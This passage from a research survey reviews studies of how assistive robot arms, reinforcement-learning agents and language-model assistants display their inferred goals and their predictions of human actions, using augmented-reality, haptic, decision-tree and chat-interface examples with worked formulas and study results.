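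The display used augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the real world. Once an object's probability of being the goal passed 50%, the robot began to help and the person's headset showed a sphere around the object. A fuller version also showed the robot's planned path as a series of virtual grippers leading to the object.

Twenty-seven people used a game controller to steer a robot that picked up four objects from a table. Each saw one of three displays: no graphics, the sphere alone, or the sphere and the path. They all worked first without assistance, then with three levels of it in random order (α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99). Everyone wore the headset, including those who saw no graphics of the robot's intent, and it indicated which object to pick up next.

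| Measure | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement during which the user gave no input | 32.7% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| Perceived predictability, on a five-point scale | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

Showing the goal and path together raised acceptance of assistance (the measure in the first row, p = 0.010) and perceived predictability (p = 0.031). Showing the goal alone made no detectable difference to either, compared with no display (p = 0.694 and p = 0.992). Usability scores also rose, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.181). Regardless of the display, stronger assistance reduced the number of commands needed. A grasp took 89 commands on average without assistance, 65 with α at 0.5, and 44 with α at 0.99. The weakest assistance made no clear difference.

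Showing the path may have helped because a robot arm sometimes has to move away from an object before approaching it, for instance when a joint has reached its limit. A user who sees only a sphere around the right object still cannot tell whether such a detour is a mistake.

With only about nine people per display, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the sphere. No group saw the path without the sphere, so any benefit could have come from the path alone. Acceptance is also a good outcome only if the robot's guess is right. Brooks and Szafir measured acceptance on successful grasps, so we learn little about whether people took back control when the robot had chosen the wrong object.

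### Showing the alternatives, and asking for help

The sphere and the path show what the robot intends to do, but not how close it came to choosing something else. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) distinguish a robot's intent from its inference. Intent is the goal the robot currently plans to reach, while inference includes the alternatives it still considers likely and how sure it is. A robot that assigns the upper shelf a 55% probability may have the same intent as one that assigns it 95%, but the less certain robot needs help much more.

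An augmented-reality headset displayed the inference by drawing a path to every possible goal. Each path's colour and transparency depended on the probability the robot assigned to that goal. The path was invisible when the probability was near zero, and changed from dull grey to bright orange as the probability rose. With two shelves at 50% each, the person would see two equally strong paths. After three upward pushes, one would be nearly full orange and the other would have almost vanished.

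These graphics are no use to someone who is looking elsewhere, so Mullen and colleagues added a wristband that could squeeze the wearer's wrist and vibrate in patterns. The robot used it at critical states, where acting on its current belief could turn out much worse than acting with knowledge of the goal:

C(s) = Σ b(g) × [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

Here b(g) is the robot's belief that the person's goal is g, a_g is the best action for that goal, and a_r is the action the robot would take on its own. The bracketed term is what the person loses if g is her goal and the robot takes a_r. The sum is her average loss, and the wristband prompts her when that loss exceeds a threshold.

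With a threshold of 1, the two shelves might give these results:

- Far from the shelves, with the belief at 50% each, moving straight ahead loses only 0.1 whichever shelf she wants. C is 0.1, and the robot carries on.
- Close to the shelves, with the same belief, moving straight ahead loses 2 either way. C is 2, and the robot prompts her.
- Close to the shelves, with 95% for the upper one, the robot heads there. It loses nothing if it is right and 4 if it is wrong. C is 0.2, and it carries on.

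The last case also occurs when she wants the third shelf, which is missing from the list. The formula counts losses only for listed goals, so the robot does not ask.

The robot also has to choose what to ask. The wristband could suggest steering up or down, or left or right, and the robot selected the prompt whose answer it expected to be most informative. The measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the goal:

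I(u) = Σ Σ b(g) × P(a | u, g) × log₂ [P(a | u, g) / P(a | u)]

The sums run over goals g and possible answers a to prompt u, and P(a | u) is the overall probability of an answer, averaged over the goals. Suppose the person would answer an up-or-down prompt with "up" 90% of the time if she wanted the upper shelf and 10% of the time if she wanted the lower one. If the robot considers both shelves equally likely, this prompt provides an average of 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the shelf. A left-or-right prompt provides no information, because her answer would be the same for both shelves.

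Ten people tested four kinds of feedback: a window on a computer screen that showed the belief and gave text alerts, augmented reality alone, the wristband alone, and augmented reality with the wristband. They taught a robot arm where to put a cup, how to avoid an obstacle and where to shelve a bottle of glue. In a fourth task, the robot lost what it had learned halfway through, and they had to teach it again. Throughout, they also played a game in which they followed a moving target with a mouse, on a screen they could not watch at the same time as the robot.

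In Mullen and colleagues' study, people spent less time steering with augmented reality and the wristband together than in any other condition (p < 0.01). With augmented reality alone, steering time did not differ significantly from that with the computer window (p = 0.55) or the wristband alone (p = 0.93), although the researchers had predicted that augmented reality would minimise it by showing people when the robot had inferred their goal. Participants also scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, presumably because they could ignore the robot until their input was required.

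The combination also scored highest on teaching efficiency, which is the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time spent steering. This partly repeats the earlier result, since less steering raises the score by definition. Every condition gave some feedback, so the study cannot show how much any of them improves on giving no feedback. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen with the wristband might work about as well.

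### How much of the belief to show

If alternatives are worth showing, displaying the robot's whole belief should work better than displaying only its top goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, keeping the inference and blending the same throughout. Their system, VOSA, infers the target from joystick input and a camera on the arm. A tablet showed either a box around the most likely object or boxes around all the candidates, with a percentage for each. Two spoken versions gave the same information through headphones. Participants also used the system without feedback and, separately, steered the arm without assistance.

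Twenty-five people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a cluttered table. With any of the four kinds of feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's real goal more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. The researchers found no significant differences between the four, so showing alternatives alongside the top goal added no measurable benefit.

Brooks and Szafir's goal-only display, by contrast, had no detectable effect, possibly because their study measured something different. A person who sees a box around the wrong bottle can steer more clearly towards the right one, which improves the robot's inference. But to let go of the controls, a person needs confidence in how the arm will move as well as in where it is going. Belsare and colleagues also had each participant try every display, which makes small effects easier to detect.

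Preferences depended on the task. On the shelving task, 52% of participants liked the full visual display best and 24% the single box. On the cluttered recycling task, 16% preferred the full display and 48% the single box. One participant said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Hardly anyone wanted to hear percentages read aloud. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

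Belsare and colleagues had trained the object detector on the items in the tasks, so the right target was on the robot's list. Showing the full list might be more useful when the target is missing, because the person can see that her goal is absent. The study therefore doesn't show that displaying alternatives is useless.

A robot can also show its guess through how it moves, without a screen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of legible motion, which is movement meant to show the user which goal the robot has inferred. In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, little better than chance, and 96% to 99% of the time with legible motion. When 15 people then used a real robot arm,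 legible motion reduced their joystick input by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Some participants in the simulation found the most exaggerated movements too assertive. Liu and colleagues warn that such movements could make a wrong guess harder for the user to ignore, though they did not directly test confident wrong guesses.

### When the display changes the evidence

The robot learns from how people steer, and people steer differently once they can see what it has inferred. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, measured this with a display that showed the robot's belief about the person's goal as percentages. In an online study, 25 people were more willing to leave the robot in control when they could see the percentages. Ten other people, who steered a real robot arm, used the joystick less with the display.

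The standard model of the person doesn't account for how the robot's displayed guess affects her steering. In the version that Hoegerman and colleagues start from, she weighs progress towards her goal against the effort of steering, and the effort counts equally whatever the robot believes. Their revised model multiplies the effort by the robot's displayed belief in her goal, so she has little reason to steer if the screen already shows 95% for that goal and good reason to push hard if it shows 5%.

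Under the revised model, letting go of the joystick becomes evidence about the person's goal. In the two-shelf example, the screen shows 73% for the upper shelf after one push up. Assume for simplicity that the person either steers straight at her goal or lets go, and that β is 3. She then lets go with probability 0.31 if she wants the upper shelf and 0.10 if she wants the lower one. If she lets go, the belief in the upper shelf rises from 0.73 to 0.89. In another in-person study, Hoegerman and colleagues compared a system that combined the display and the learning with systems that had only one of them, and the results favoured the combination.

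The revised model works only if the person has looked at the screen. Mullen and colleagues' participants were often looking at a game, and a robot that treated their inactivity as agreement would have grown more confident without good reason. If someone wants the missing third shelf and pauses to work out why it isn't on the screen, the robot would also grow more confident in the wrong shelf.

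## How can a reinforcement-learning agent's predictions of human actions be made visible?

A robot that infers goals with Bayes' rule stores its guess as a list of probabilities, so a designer only has to decide how to draw them. An agent that learns from reward may have no such list, so the designer first has to find out whether the agent predicts human actions at all and, if it does, where that prediction is represented.

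### Two gaps in a wall

Suppose a robot and a person approach a wall with two gaps. If they choose the same gap, they collide and the robot loses 10 points. If they choose different gaps, it gains 5. The robot's partner model gives a probability of 0.7 that the person will go left, so the robot can expect these rewards:

left: 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5

right: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−10) = 0.5

Consider a robot that gains 5 points if it and a person go different ways and loses 10 if they go the same way. If p is its predicted probability that the person will go left, it can expect 15p − 10 points from going right and 5 − 15p from going left, so it goes right whenever p is above 0.5. It makes the same move at 0.51, where it can expect to lose 2.35 points, as at 0.99, where it can expect to gain 4.85. Someone who sees it go right learns only that p is above 0.5. If p were 0.7, an arrow labelled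 "70%" would show them the robot's actual prediction.

That number is useful to a person who wants to go right herself. Suppose she steps to the right, and in the partner model people do this with probability 0.8 if they are heading right and 0.2 if they are heading left. If p was 0.7, the step lowers it to 0.37 and the robot switches to the left gap. If p was 0.95, she needs three such steps to make the robot switch, and she may reach the wall first. An arrow showing only the robot's next move would warn her of the collision in both cases, and she would probably give way. If she could see p, she could also tell how easily she could get the robot to give way instead.

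With more options, the robot's behaviour reveals more. If it can also wait without penalty, it will do so whenever p is between one third and two thirds, so waiting shows that it is unsure. But it still behaves the same way when p is 0.7 as when p is 0.99.

### Where the prediction sits

The robot at the wall plans with a separate partner model. It calculates each gap's value from p, so if someone changed p from 0.7 to 0.3, the robot would go left. An arrow based on p is therefore a faithful display. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot like this for a maze in which two players open doors for each other. Their robot keeps a probability for each way the person might begin and updates them as she moves, assuming that she prefers short routes.

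A partner model can also include what a person believes. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) describes agents that model what people think the agent intends. The agents use this model to choose actions that make their goals easier for people to infer, much as in legible robot motion.

Other agents encounter a model of people only in training. Many experiments use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both receive the same reward for each serving. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained Overcooked agents alongside imitations of human players. Researchers make such imitations by behaviour cloning, which means fitting a network to recorded human play until it gives a realistic probability for each move. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor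 for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that agents cooperate better after training with imitations of people.

The imitation predicts human moves explicitly, but the finished agent can play without running it. If the imitation went left in 70% of training games, an agent at the wall would learn to go right, and its preference for the right gap would be the only trace of that 70%. A designer could still run the imitation during the game and show its predictions on screen. They might be good forecasts of a typical player, but changing them would not change what the agent does.

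In *Co-GAIL*, Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) built an estimate of the human partner into the agent itself. They recorded pairs of people doing a task together and trained a policy that produces actions for both partners. A second network uses the recent situation and the person's last action to summarise her strategy as a code of two numbers between −1 and 1. The robot's policy takes this code as an input, so the code can affect what the robot does.

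A code such as (0.4, −0.7) means nothing to a person, but when the researchers plotted the codes for recorded games, games with the same strategy tended to fall in the same region. A designer could label the regions and translate a code into a sentence such as "You will press the button while I fetch the treasure". Training also produces a human policy, which turns a situation and a code into a human action. Co-GAIL discards this policy once the robot works with a real person, but an interface could keep it and draw its output as arrows. The arrows and the robot's actions would depend on the same code, but the robot would not use the arrows.

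There is little evidence that Co-GAIL interprets people's actions correctly. Four people each attempted every task 20 times with the robot. They succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials in a maze game, and in 50% to 70% when they had to put an object in a drawer. When Pandya and colleagues tried the maze model with new people in a pilot, the robot finished the game with only 25% of them under one strategy. Such a failure could come from a wrong code or from a poor response to a correct one. Displaying the code would help a developer tell which had happened.

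An agent that learns by self-play practises with copies of itself. If the copies usually take the left gap, the agent learns to take the right one, and it will collide with a person who also goes right. Its behaviour depends on what its partner does, but it makes no separate prediction that an interface could display.

Training with a real person doesn't necessarily give an agent a component that predicts human actions either. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), a person and a robot tilted a tray together to roll a ball into a hole, each controlling one direction of tilt. The agent received eight numbers: the ball's position and velocity, the tray's two angles and how fast each angle was changing. The person affected these numbers only by tilting the tray. The agent could adapt to a player over 80 short games without any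 component that predicted the player's next movement.

The agent's value estimates may reflect what its partners did. If an agent at the wall has learned that going right is worth 0.5 points, a designer who knows the rewards can solve 15p − 10 = 0.5 and recover the probability of 0.7. This works because the game has one step and one unknown. In a game of several hundred steps, many different patterns of partner behavior could produce the same value. The recovered probability would also describe the agent's training partners, who may have behaved differently from the person now playing.

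### Arrows, heat maps and rollouts

To show a prediction for a single step, an interface can draw an arrow for each move the person might make, with wider arrows for more probable moves. At the wall, she would see a thick arrow to the left gap and a thin one to the right.

Longer predictions are harder to draw. An Overcooked player has six possible actions at each time step, so three steps allow 216 sequences. Drawing only the most probable action at each step can produce a path that nobody would take. Suppose a person will move up and then left with probability 0.35, up and then right with probability 0.25, or left and then up with probability 0.40. Up is the most probable first move (0.60) and the most probable second move (0.40), but the person will never move up twice. Predicting and drawing whole routes avoids this mistake.

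A heat map can show many routes at once by colouring each place according to the probability that the person will be there in, say, three seconds. It doesn't show the order of the person's movements or which route leads where. It also needs a clear label, because researchers use similar pictures for other purposes. Shafti and colleagues made heat maps of the tray that showed where each agent's policy had changed most during training with its player. The policy had changed most near the hole for two players who did well, and around the barrier in the middle for two who did badly. Someone could easily mistake these maps for a forecast of where the player would steer.

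A rollout is a simulated continuation of the game. The program starts from the current situation, picks a human action according to the partner model's probabilities, lets the agent respond, and repeats. In 100 rollouts of the two-gap game, the person would go left in about 70. An animation of one rollout is easy to follow, but it shows only one possible future, usually the more probable one. Errors also accumulate from step to step. If each predicted move has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step rollout has an 11% chance of being right throughout.

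A designer can make rollouts for a self-play agent by putting a copy of the agent in the person's place. The animation then shows what the agent would do in the person's position. This is a reasonable approximation of the partner the agent trained with, but the agent doesn't use these rollouts when it acts.

### A decision tree with a branch for the partner

A decision tree chooses an action by checking explicit conditions, so people can read the program itself. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write Co-π-tree, a pair of trees for playing Overcooked. The prediction tree identifies what the partner is probably doing, such as picking up an onion or delivering soup. The action tree then uses that prediction to select the agent's own action.

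The language model, GPT-4o, also converts the trees into code. The code plays test games, and the language model uses a record of the games to revise the branches that caused problems. The program keeps a revision only if the reward is at least as high as before. No network learns from reward, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, although the agent does the same job as the reinforcement-learning agents it competes with.

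Some of the rules in the first version of the prediction tree are easy to check. If the partner has just picked up an onion and is still holding it, the tree predicts that she will put it in a pot. If she has just delivered soup and her hands are empty, it predicts that she will fetch a dish. If she was about to fetch an onion instead, she could point to the exact rule that was wrong. Developers can also find and fix faulty rules this way. In one kitchen, the initial action tree sometimes made the agent pick up a dish when adding onions would have been more useful. Changes to that rule and others raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7.

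Even readable rules can mislead someone who doesn't know the order in which they run. The initial action tree has a general rule for an agent with empty hands, followed by several rules that also depend on the partner's predicted action. If the program stops at the first rule that fits, those later rules will never run.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the prediction contributed by comparing three versions of the agent. They paired each version with other AI agents in five kitchens and in both player positions. Averaging the ten results for each version gives the following scores:

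| Version | Use of the prediction during play | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both trees, connected | The action tree uses it | 154 |
| Both trees, not connected | The action tree ignores it | 155 |
| Action tree only | The agent makes no prediction | 145 |

The connected version did better than the version without prediction in all ten settings, but the advantage was small compared with the standard deviations of the scores, which ranged from 15 to 35 points. The unconnected version did best in six of the ten settings. Its prediction tree had no effect during play, though it had helped the language model write the action tree.

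When twenty volunteers played with the agents, the connected version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, followed by the unconnected version and then the one without prediction. Most of the statistical comparisons also favoured the connected version. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason: if the agent predicts that the person will deliver a finished soup, it can start on the next one instead of duplicating her work.

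A display built on the unconnected version could mislead users. It could show a prediction of the partner's action beside every move, and the prediction might be accurate, but it would have no influence on what the agent did next. The problem would not show up in the agent's scores, which were about as good as those of the connected version. Someone would have to read the action tree to check whether its conditions use the prediction.

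Co-π-tree's decisions took 97.1% less time than the average for two systems that query a language model during play, so a live display would have a prediction ready at each step. In test games with AI partners, the program records whether each prediction was correct. An interface could use a similar record to show how often the agent had been right about the person so far. The study with volunteers measured reward but did not test whether people could understand or correct the agent by reading its trees.

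### Same state, different past

Most reinforcement-learning policies are neural networks without readable rules. A designer can still test whether such an agent uses information about its partner by holding the current state fixed and changing only the partner's past. The designer would look for a difference like the one in the initial Co-π-tree, which predicts that, in the same kitchen, a partner with empty hands will pick up an onion if she has just put one in a pot, but a dish if she has just delivered soup.

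If the agent is a neural network, the tester may see only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent at the wall goes right with probability 0.9 if the person went left in the last five games, and with probability 0.2 if she went right. The situation at the wall is identical, so the agent must be using her past actions. This doesn't prove that it computed a prediction, because it may have learned a direct rule to go right after a run of lefts. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, her past doesn't affect this decision, though it might affect others.

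The invented history has to be consistent with the current state. If the history includes the partner delivering three soups but the score is zero, the agent may behave strangely because it has never encountered that combination.

The method cannot work on an agent that receives no history. The tray-tilting agent received only the eight current numbers, so Shafti and colleagues compared agents that had trained with different people. They gave each agent the same 1,265,625 states and measured how closely the agents' actions matched. Participants generally played better with an unfamiliar agent if it acted like the one they had trained with. This suggests that each agent had learned something about its player, although only seven people took part. That information is in the network's weights and does not change when someone else plays.

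A related calculation can identify the moments when a prediction matters most. Pandya and colleagues looked for states in which the agent would act differently depending on the strategy that the team was following. For k strategies, they used:

D(s) = (1/k²) × Σ KL(π(· | s, zᵢ) ‖ π(· | s, zⱼ))

Here π(· | s, zᵢ) is the set of action probabilities in state s under strategy zᵢ, and the sum covers every pair of strategies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the agent at the wall goes right with probability 0.9 under one strategy and 0.1 under the other. With natural logarithms, D is 0.88. In the corridor leading to the wall, the agent walks straight ahead under both strategies, so D is 0.

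In the experiments, the high-value states were mostly those just before the two players committed to a strategy. An interface could show the agent's prediction only at those points.

### Showing what the agent will do

A display of the agent's own next moves is useful, but it does not show the agent's model of the person. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested such a display in Overcooked. The agents were networks that chose one action at a time and had no plan to display, so the researchers trained another network to predict what each agent would do. This second network used the last ten steps of the game to predict the agent's next three actions, which appeared on the screen as arrows and icons. Because the predictions came from a separate model, the display might not faithfully represent the agent's real moves.

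Eighty-seven people took part. One group saw the trained network's predictions, another saw random predictions and a third saw none. Each participant played 80-second games in five kitchens with two agents. One agent had learned by self-play, and the other had practised with partners of varying skill, which made it more cooperative.

The trained predictions significantly increased the reward in four of the five kitchens. They helped with both agents, including the cooperative one, which already scored well. Participants also rated themselves better able to predict the agent's intention. Random arrows produced no such benefit, so merely having something on the screen does not explain the improvement. People did not report greater satisfaction with the agent itself, as would be expected since the agents were the same in all groups.

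In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served the soup, and their paths hardly crossed. The predictions there were right for 78% of the self-play agent's actions and 83% of the cooperative agent's, but they made no significant difference. In another kitchen, where several ways of dividing the work made sense, only 60% of the self-play agent's predicted actions were right, yet people still benefited. Knowing the agent's next move seems to help mainly when the players could otherwise get in each other's way.

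The network was usually less accurate with people than in tests with AI partners. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that people behave more randomly and create situations that the training data did not contain. They also warn that someone could manipulate such a predictor to mislead players.

At the wall, these arrows would show the robot heading for the right gap. In one recorded game, an agent avoided the shortest route because a person was standing in it, and the arrows showed the detour. But the arrows look the same whether an agent takes a detour because it predicts where a person will go or only because of where she is standing.

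### Explaining a joint strategy

A two-player strategy covers both players' actions, so an explanation of it also shows what the robot expects the person to do. Pandya and colleagues tested such explanations with a maze game and a navigation game. In the maze, each player has to collect a jewel from behind a door that stays open only while the other player stands on a button. The players can do this in several orders, and they waste time if they have different ones in mind.

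To explain a strategy, the researchers grouped recorded games by strategy and found the landmark states that every game in a group passed through. They showed these states as a series of pictures with short captions written by ChatGPT. One caption began "H moves up to Upper button", where H is the human player, and then described the robot collecting the jewel.

The researchers recruited 49 people and analysed results from 43 after technical errors. Some participants saw pictures of the landmarks, some a video of the whole strategy, some a video that paused at each landmark, and some received no explanation. In the maze, people who saw the pictures or the paused video finished their first game significantly faster than those with no explanation. The video without pauses had no significant effect. In the navigation game, where a person and two robots only had to avoid colliding, all three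 kinds of explanation made the first game faster and the collaboration feel more fluent.

Explanations also changed what people did. People who got no explanation tended to repeat their first strategy, while those shown the landmarks tried more strategies in both games. In the maze, people followed the robot's suggestion more often after seeing pictures than after seeing a plain video. The explanations made no significant difference when people later played with a new partner that followed a random strategy and gave no explanation. The groups had only 7 to 14 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

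An explanation of this kind, shown before play begins, proposes what a person should do if the team follows the robot's strategy. Once the maze game started, the robot updated its belief about which strategy the person had actually chosen, and that belief would have been the prediction to display. Someone who ignored the suggested button could then have seen whether the robot's belief had changed in response.

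### Predictions about people, shown to people

Some displays in automated cars show passengers the car's estimate of what a pedestrian intends to do. Colley, Bräuner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*, found that presenting more information increased trust.

A larger study found less support for showing predictions. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, Colley, Rädler, Glimmann and colleagues showed 216 people online a recorded drive with graphics on a simulated windshield showing what the car detected, predicted and planned to do. Participants rated the prediction graphics worst, and poorer opinions of the graphics were associated with poorer opinions of the car's abilities. The researchers also found signs that people trusted automated cars too much, so a display that lowers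 trust is not necessarily bad. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), which appears to summarise the same study, reports that showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

These results apply only partly to the robot at the wall. The pedestrian isn't the user of the car, so the display doesn't show a user model. A passenger also has no special knowledge of what the pedestrian will do and must wait to see whether the prediction is right. The person at the wall knows which gap she is heading for, so she can recognise a wrong prediction immediately.

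The chess program Maia predicts human players' moves, but it learned by imitating recorded games rather than by reinforcement learning. A chess interface could use such a program to show how likely players of a given strength are to choose each move. These predictions might be wrong about the individual user because they describe players at that level in general.

Very few studies have shown people an agent's prediction of their own next action, and there may be none with a reinforcement-learning agent. Hoegerman and colleagues came close by displaying percentages to people steering a robot, but the percentages referred to goals. One reason such studies are rare may be that people already know what they are about to do. They don't know the agent's next move, so that is the obvious thing to display. A prediction of their own move becomes useful when it is wrong, or when they want to know how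 hard it will be to change the agent's course.

A study of such displays would have to account for the fact that people may follow the prediction they see. Suppose 70% of people would go left at the wall and the screen always predicts left. If half of the others switch because of the display, the prediction will be right 85% of the time, although the partner model is no better than before. Researchers would also need to measure the model's accuracy with the display hidden. They could include a group that sees random predictions, as Wang, Chen and colleagues did, and another that sees the agent's next move. Comparing the groups would show whether seeing the agent's prediction of their actions helps people more than seeing its next move.

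## How do chat and desktop assistants display inferred goals?

An assistant built on a language model can state its guess about a person's goal in an ordinary sentence, which the person can dispute without learning to read a heat map or a probability. It can also propose goals that its designers never listed, whereas most of the robot arms described earlier chose from a list made in advance. For example, if a person writes "I need something plain and dark to wear on Friday," a chatbot can propose "dress for a funeral" as the goal.

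Goals written by a language model are harder to trace than beliefs a robot computes with Bayes' rule, where a formula connects each push of the joystick to the belief on the screen. The language model has no such formula, and a plausible goal may be based on very little evidence. Designers have therefore focused on showing where a goal came from and letting people change it.

### From conversation to a list of goals

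Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, presented a chat interface that keeps track of what the user has asked for during a long conversation. It works in three steps, each a separate prompt to a language model (GPT-4o in their version):

1. **Infer.** The model reads the user's latest message and lists the goals in it. The prompt defines a goal as a question, request, offer or suggestion that the chatbot should respond to.
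2. **Merge.** The model compares the new goals with earlier ones. It combines goals that are similar, replaces an old goal that a new one contradicts, and keeps the rest.
3. **Evaluate.** The model reads the chatbot's response and decides whether it confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal. It also writes an explanation and copies out phrases from the response as evidence.

Suppose the traveller asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday, then adds that she has to arrive by noon. OnGoal should keep both goals. If the chatbot offers a cheap flight that lands at 3 pm, the response confirms the first goal and contradicts the second. If she then writes that the price no longer matters, the new goal should replace the request for a cheap flight.

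A mistake in the merging step can hide later mistakes. If the model combined the two goals into "find a convenient flight", the noon deadline would disappear from the list. The evaluation covers only the goals on the list, so a 3 pm arrival might then pass as convenient.

Most of these goals are shortened versions of goals the user stated, so "attend a funeral" would probably appear only if the traveller mentioned one. The model that tracks the goals runs separately from the chatbot, so the chatbot may not be acting on the goals listed.

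OnGoal displays small marks under each message. Marks under the user's message show the goals the system found in it. Marks under a response are green for goals it confirms, red for goals it contradicts and yellow for goals it ignores. Clicking on a mark opens the explanation and highlights the relevant phrases. A panel beside the chat lists all the goals, and the user can lock a goal so that it never merges with another, restore one that has merged, or mark one as complete so that the system stops evaluating it. Selecting a goal filters the chat to the responses evaluated against it, and the user can then highlight sentences that recur across them.

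### What the goal marks changed

Twenty people, mostly computing students, took part in a study of OnGoal. Each had 15 minutes to write a five-paragraph article with a chatbot for two imaginary bosses whose demands conflicted. One wanted conversational language, storytelling and rich imagery, while the other wanted formal language, research evidence and facts instead of figures of speech. Ten participants used OnGoal, and the other ten used a plain version that listed the same goals but did not show whether the responses met them.

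The researchers loaded the six goals into both versions in advance and switched off the buttons for locking, completing and restoring goals. The study therefore tested the coloured marks, explanations and highlighting, but not how well OnGoal infers what someone wants or whether people benefit from editing the list.

| Average | Plain version | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, as reported by participants | 3.9 | 2.7 |
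| Effort of reviewing earlier responses (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Time spent rechecking earlier responses after the task | 16.8 s | 30.0 s |
| Participants' rating of whether a response met a goal (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Goals confirmed, according to the system (out of 6) | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Coscia and colleagues treated a difference as significant if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The intervals for mental demand were clearly separate. Those for reviewing effort, rechecking time and participants' ratings overlapped slightly, although the researchers reported strong evidence for these differences too. Intervals can overlap slightly even when there is a real difference, but estimates from ten people per group are rough.

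The marks also seem to have changed how people wrote their prompts. Users of the plain version often put every goal into one long first prompt and repeated it when the response fell short. OnGoal users were more likely to pick out a neglected goal and tell the chatbot which part of the article to change.

OnGoal made the work feel easier, but there is no sign that it improved the articles. Its users believed that the chatbot met their goals more often than users of the plain version did, but the system's own evaluations, which ran hidden in the plain version, showed no such difference. The highlighted evidence may have helped people notice passages they would have missed, or the green marks may have persuaded them that their goals had been met. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading the system's explanation, which fits either account.

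Persuasion would be a concern because participants rated the accuracy of the evaluation step only 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the inference step. They also had no way to tell the system that an evaluation was wrong. One said, "I was fighting the LLM for what I wanted." Another was confused when the system marked a goal as ignored, because the part of the response that this participant cared about did satisfy it. Coscia and colleagues suggest letting users rate or edit the evaluations.

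### From screenshots to life goals

Chatbot users write requests, but software that watches a screen has to infer goals from behaviour that wasn't addressed to it. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that infers these goals at four levels. The lower three come from Activity Theory, which classifies behaviour by its purpose. The highest level consists of "strivings", psychologist Robert Emmons's term for the long-term pursuits that a person keeps returning to.

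| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | An event on the screen | Searching for a footballer's retirement |
| Action | Operations with the same immediate purpose | Reading about the footballer after a friend mentioned a match |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a common motive | Coping with homesickness through food, music, news and family messages |
| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind one or more activities | Keeping up cultural identity and family ties while living abroad |

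Tempo first asks the user twelve questions about matters such as roles, routines and sources of stress, without asking for their goals. It then takes screenshots and deletes any that contain personal details such as card numbers. A model that can process images describes the rest, and Tempo extracts operations from the descriptions. It groups these into actions, starting a new one when the purpose seems to change, even if the person stays in the same application. The language model then proposes activities and checks each proposal against the existing ones, which it can revise or merge. Finally, it writes the strivings, and Tempo uses a second prompt to check the draft for faults such as redundancy.

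Observing someone for longer does not always reveal what they are trying to do. A person comparing rents and schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family or to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. Tempo therefore lets the user rewrite a goal, move an activity to a different goal, merge two entries or remove one. It labels each edited entry and includes it in later prompts as a constraint. It also blocks automatic attempts to rename, merge or delete the entry.

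The levels help the user find the source of a mistake. For example, Tempo had interpreted some of the first author's Slack messages as an effort to build a professional community. The evidence under that activity was administrative messages about ethics approval and coordinating a paper. When the author removed the activity, Tempo moved its actions to a research activity and merged two goals into one.

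Fourteen people ran Tempo on their own computers for a week, then rated and edited its results in the laboratory. On a scale from −3 to +3, the goals averaged 1.25 for accuracy, and participants gave 80% of them a score of at least 1. A version that skipped the intermediate levels did almost as well, with 79%. Including the levels made more difference to ratings of how well the whole set of goals represented what the person was working towards, raising them by about 0.7 points. The version without levels described one participant's goal as refining a game through repeated play-testing. The full version described it as establishing a professional identity outside his degree, which is more informative about his purpose but harder to check.

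Participants edited goals in two views. One showed each goal with its full reasoning trace of activities, actions and screenshots, and the other showed only the goal and the screenshots. On the same seven-point scale, participants rated the full trace 2.14 points higher for transparency and 1.71 points higher for the usefulness of its evidence. All 14 found the evidence in the full trace useful, compared with 10 for the screenshots alone. With only screenshots, participants could see that a goal was wrong but struggled to tell why.

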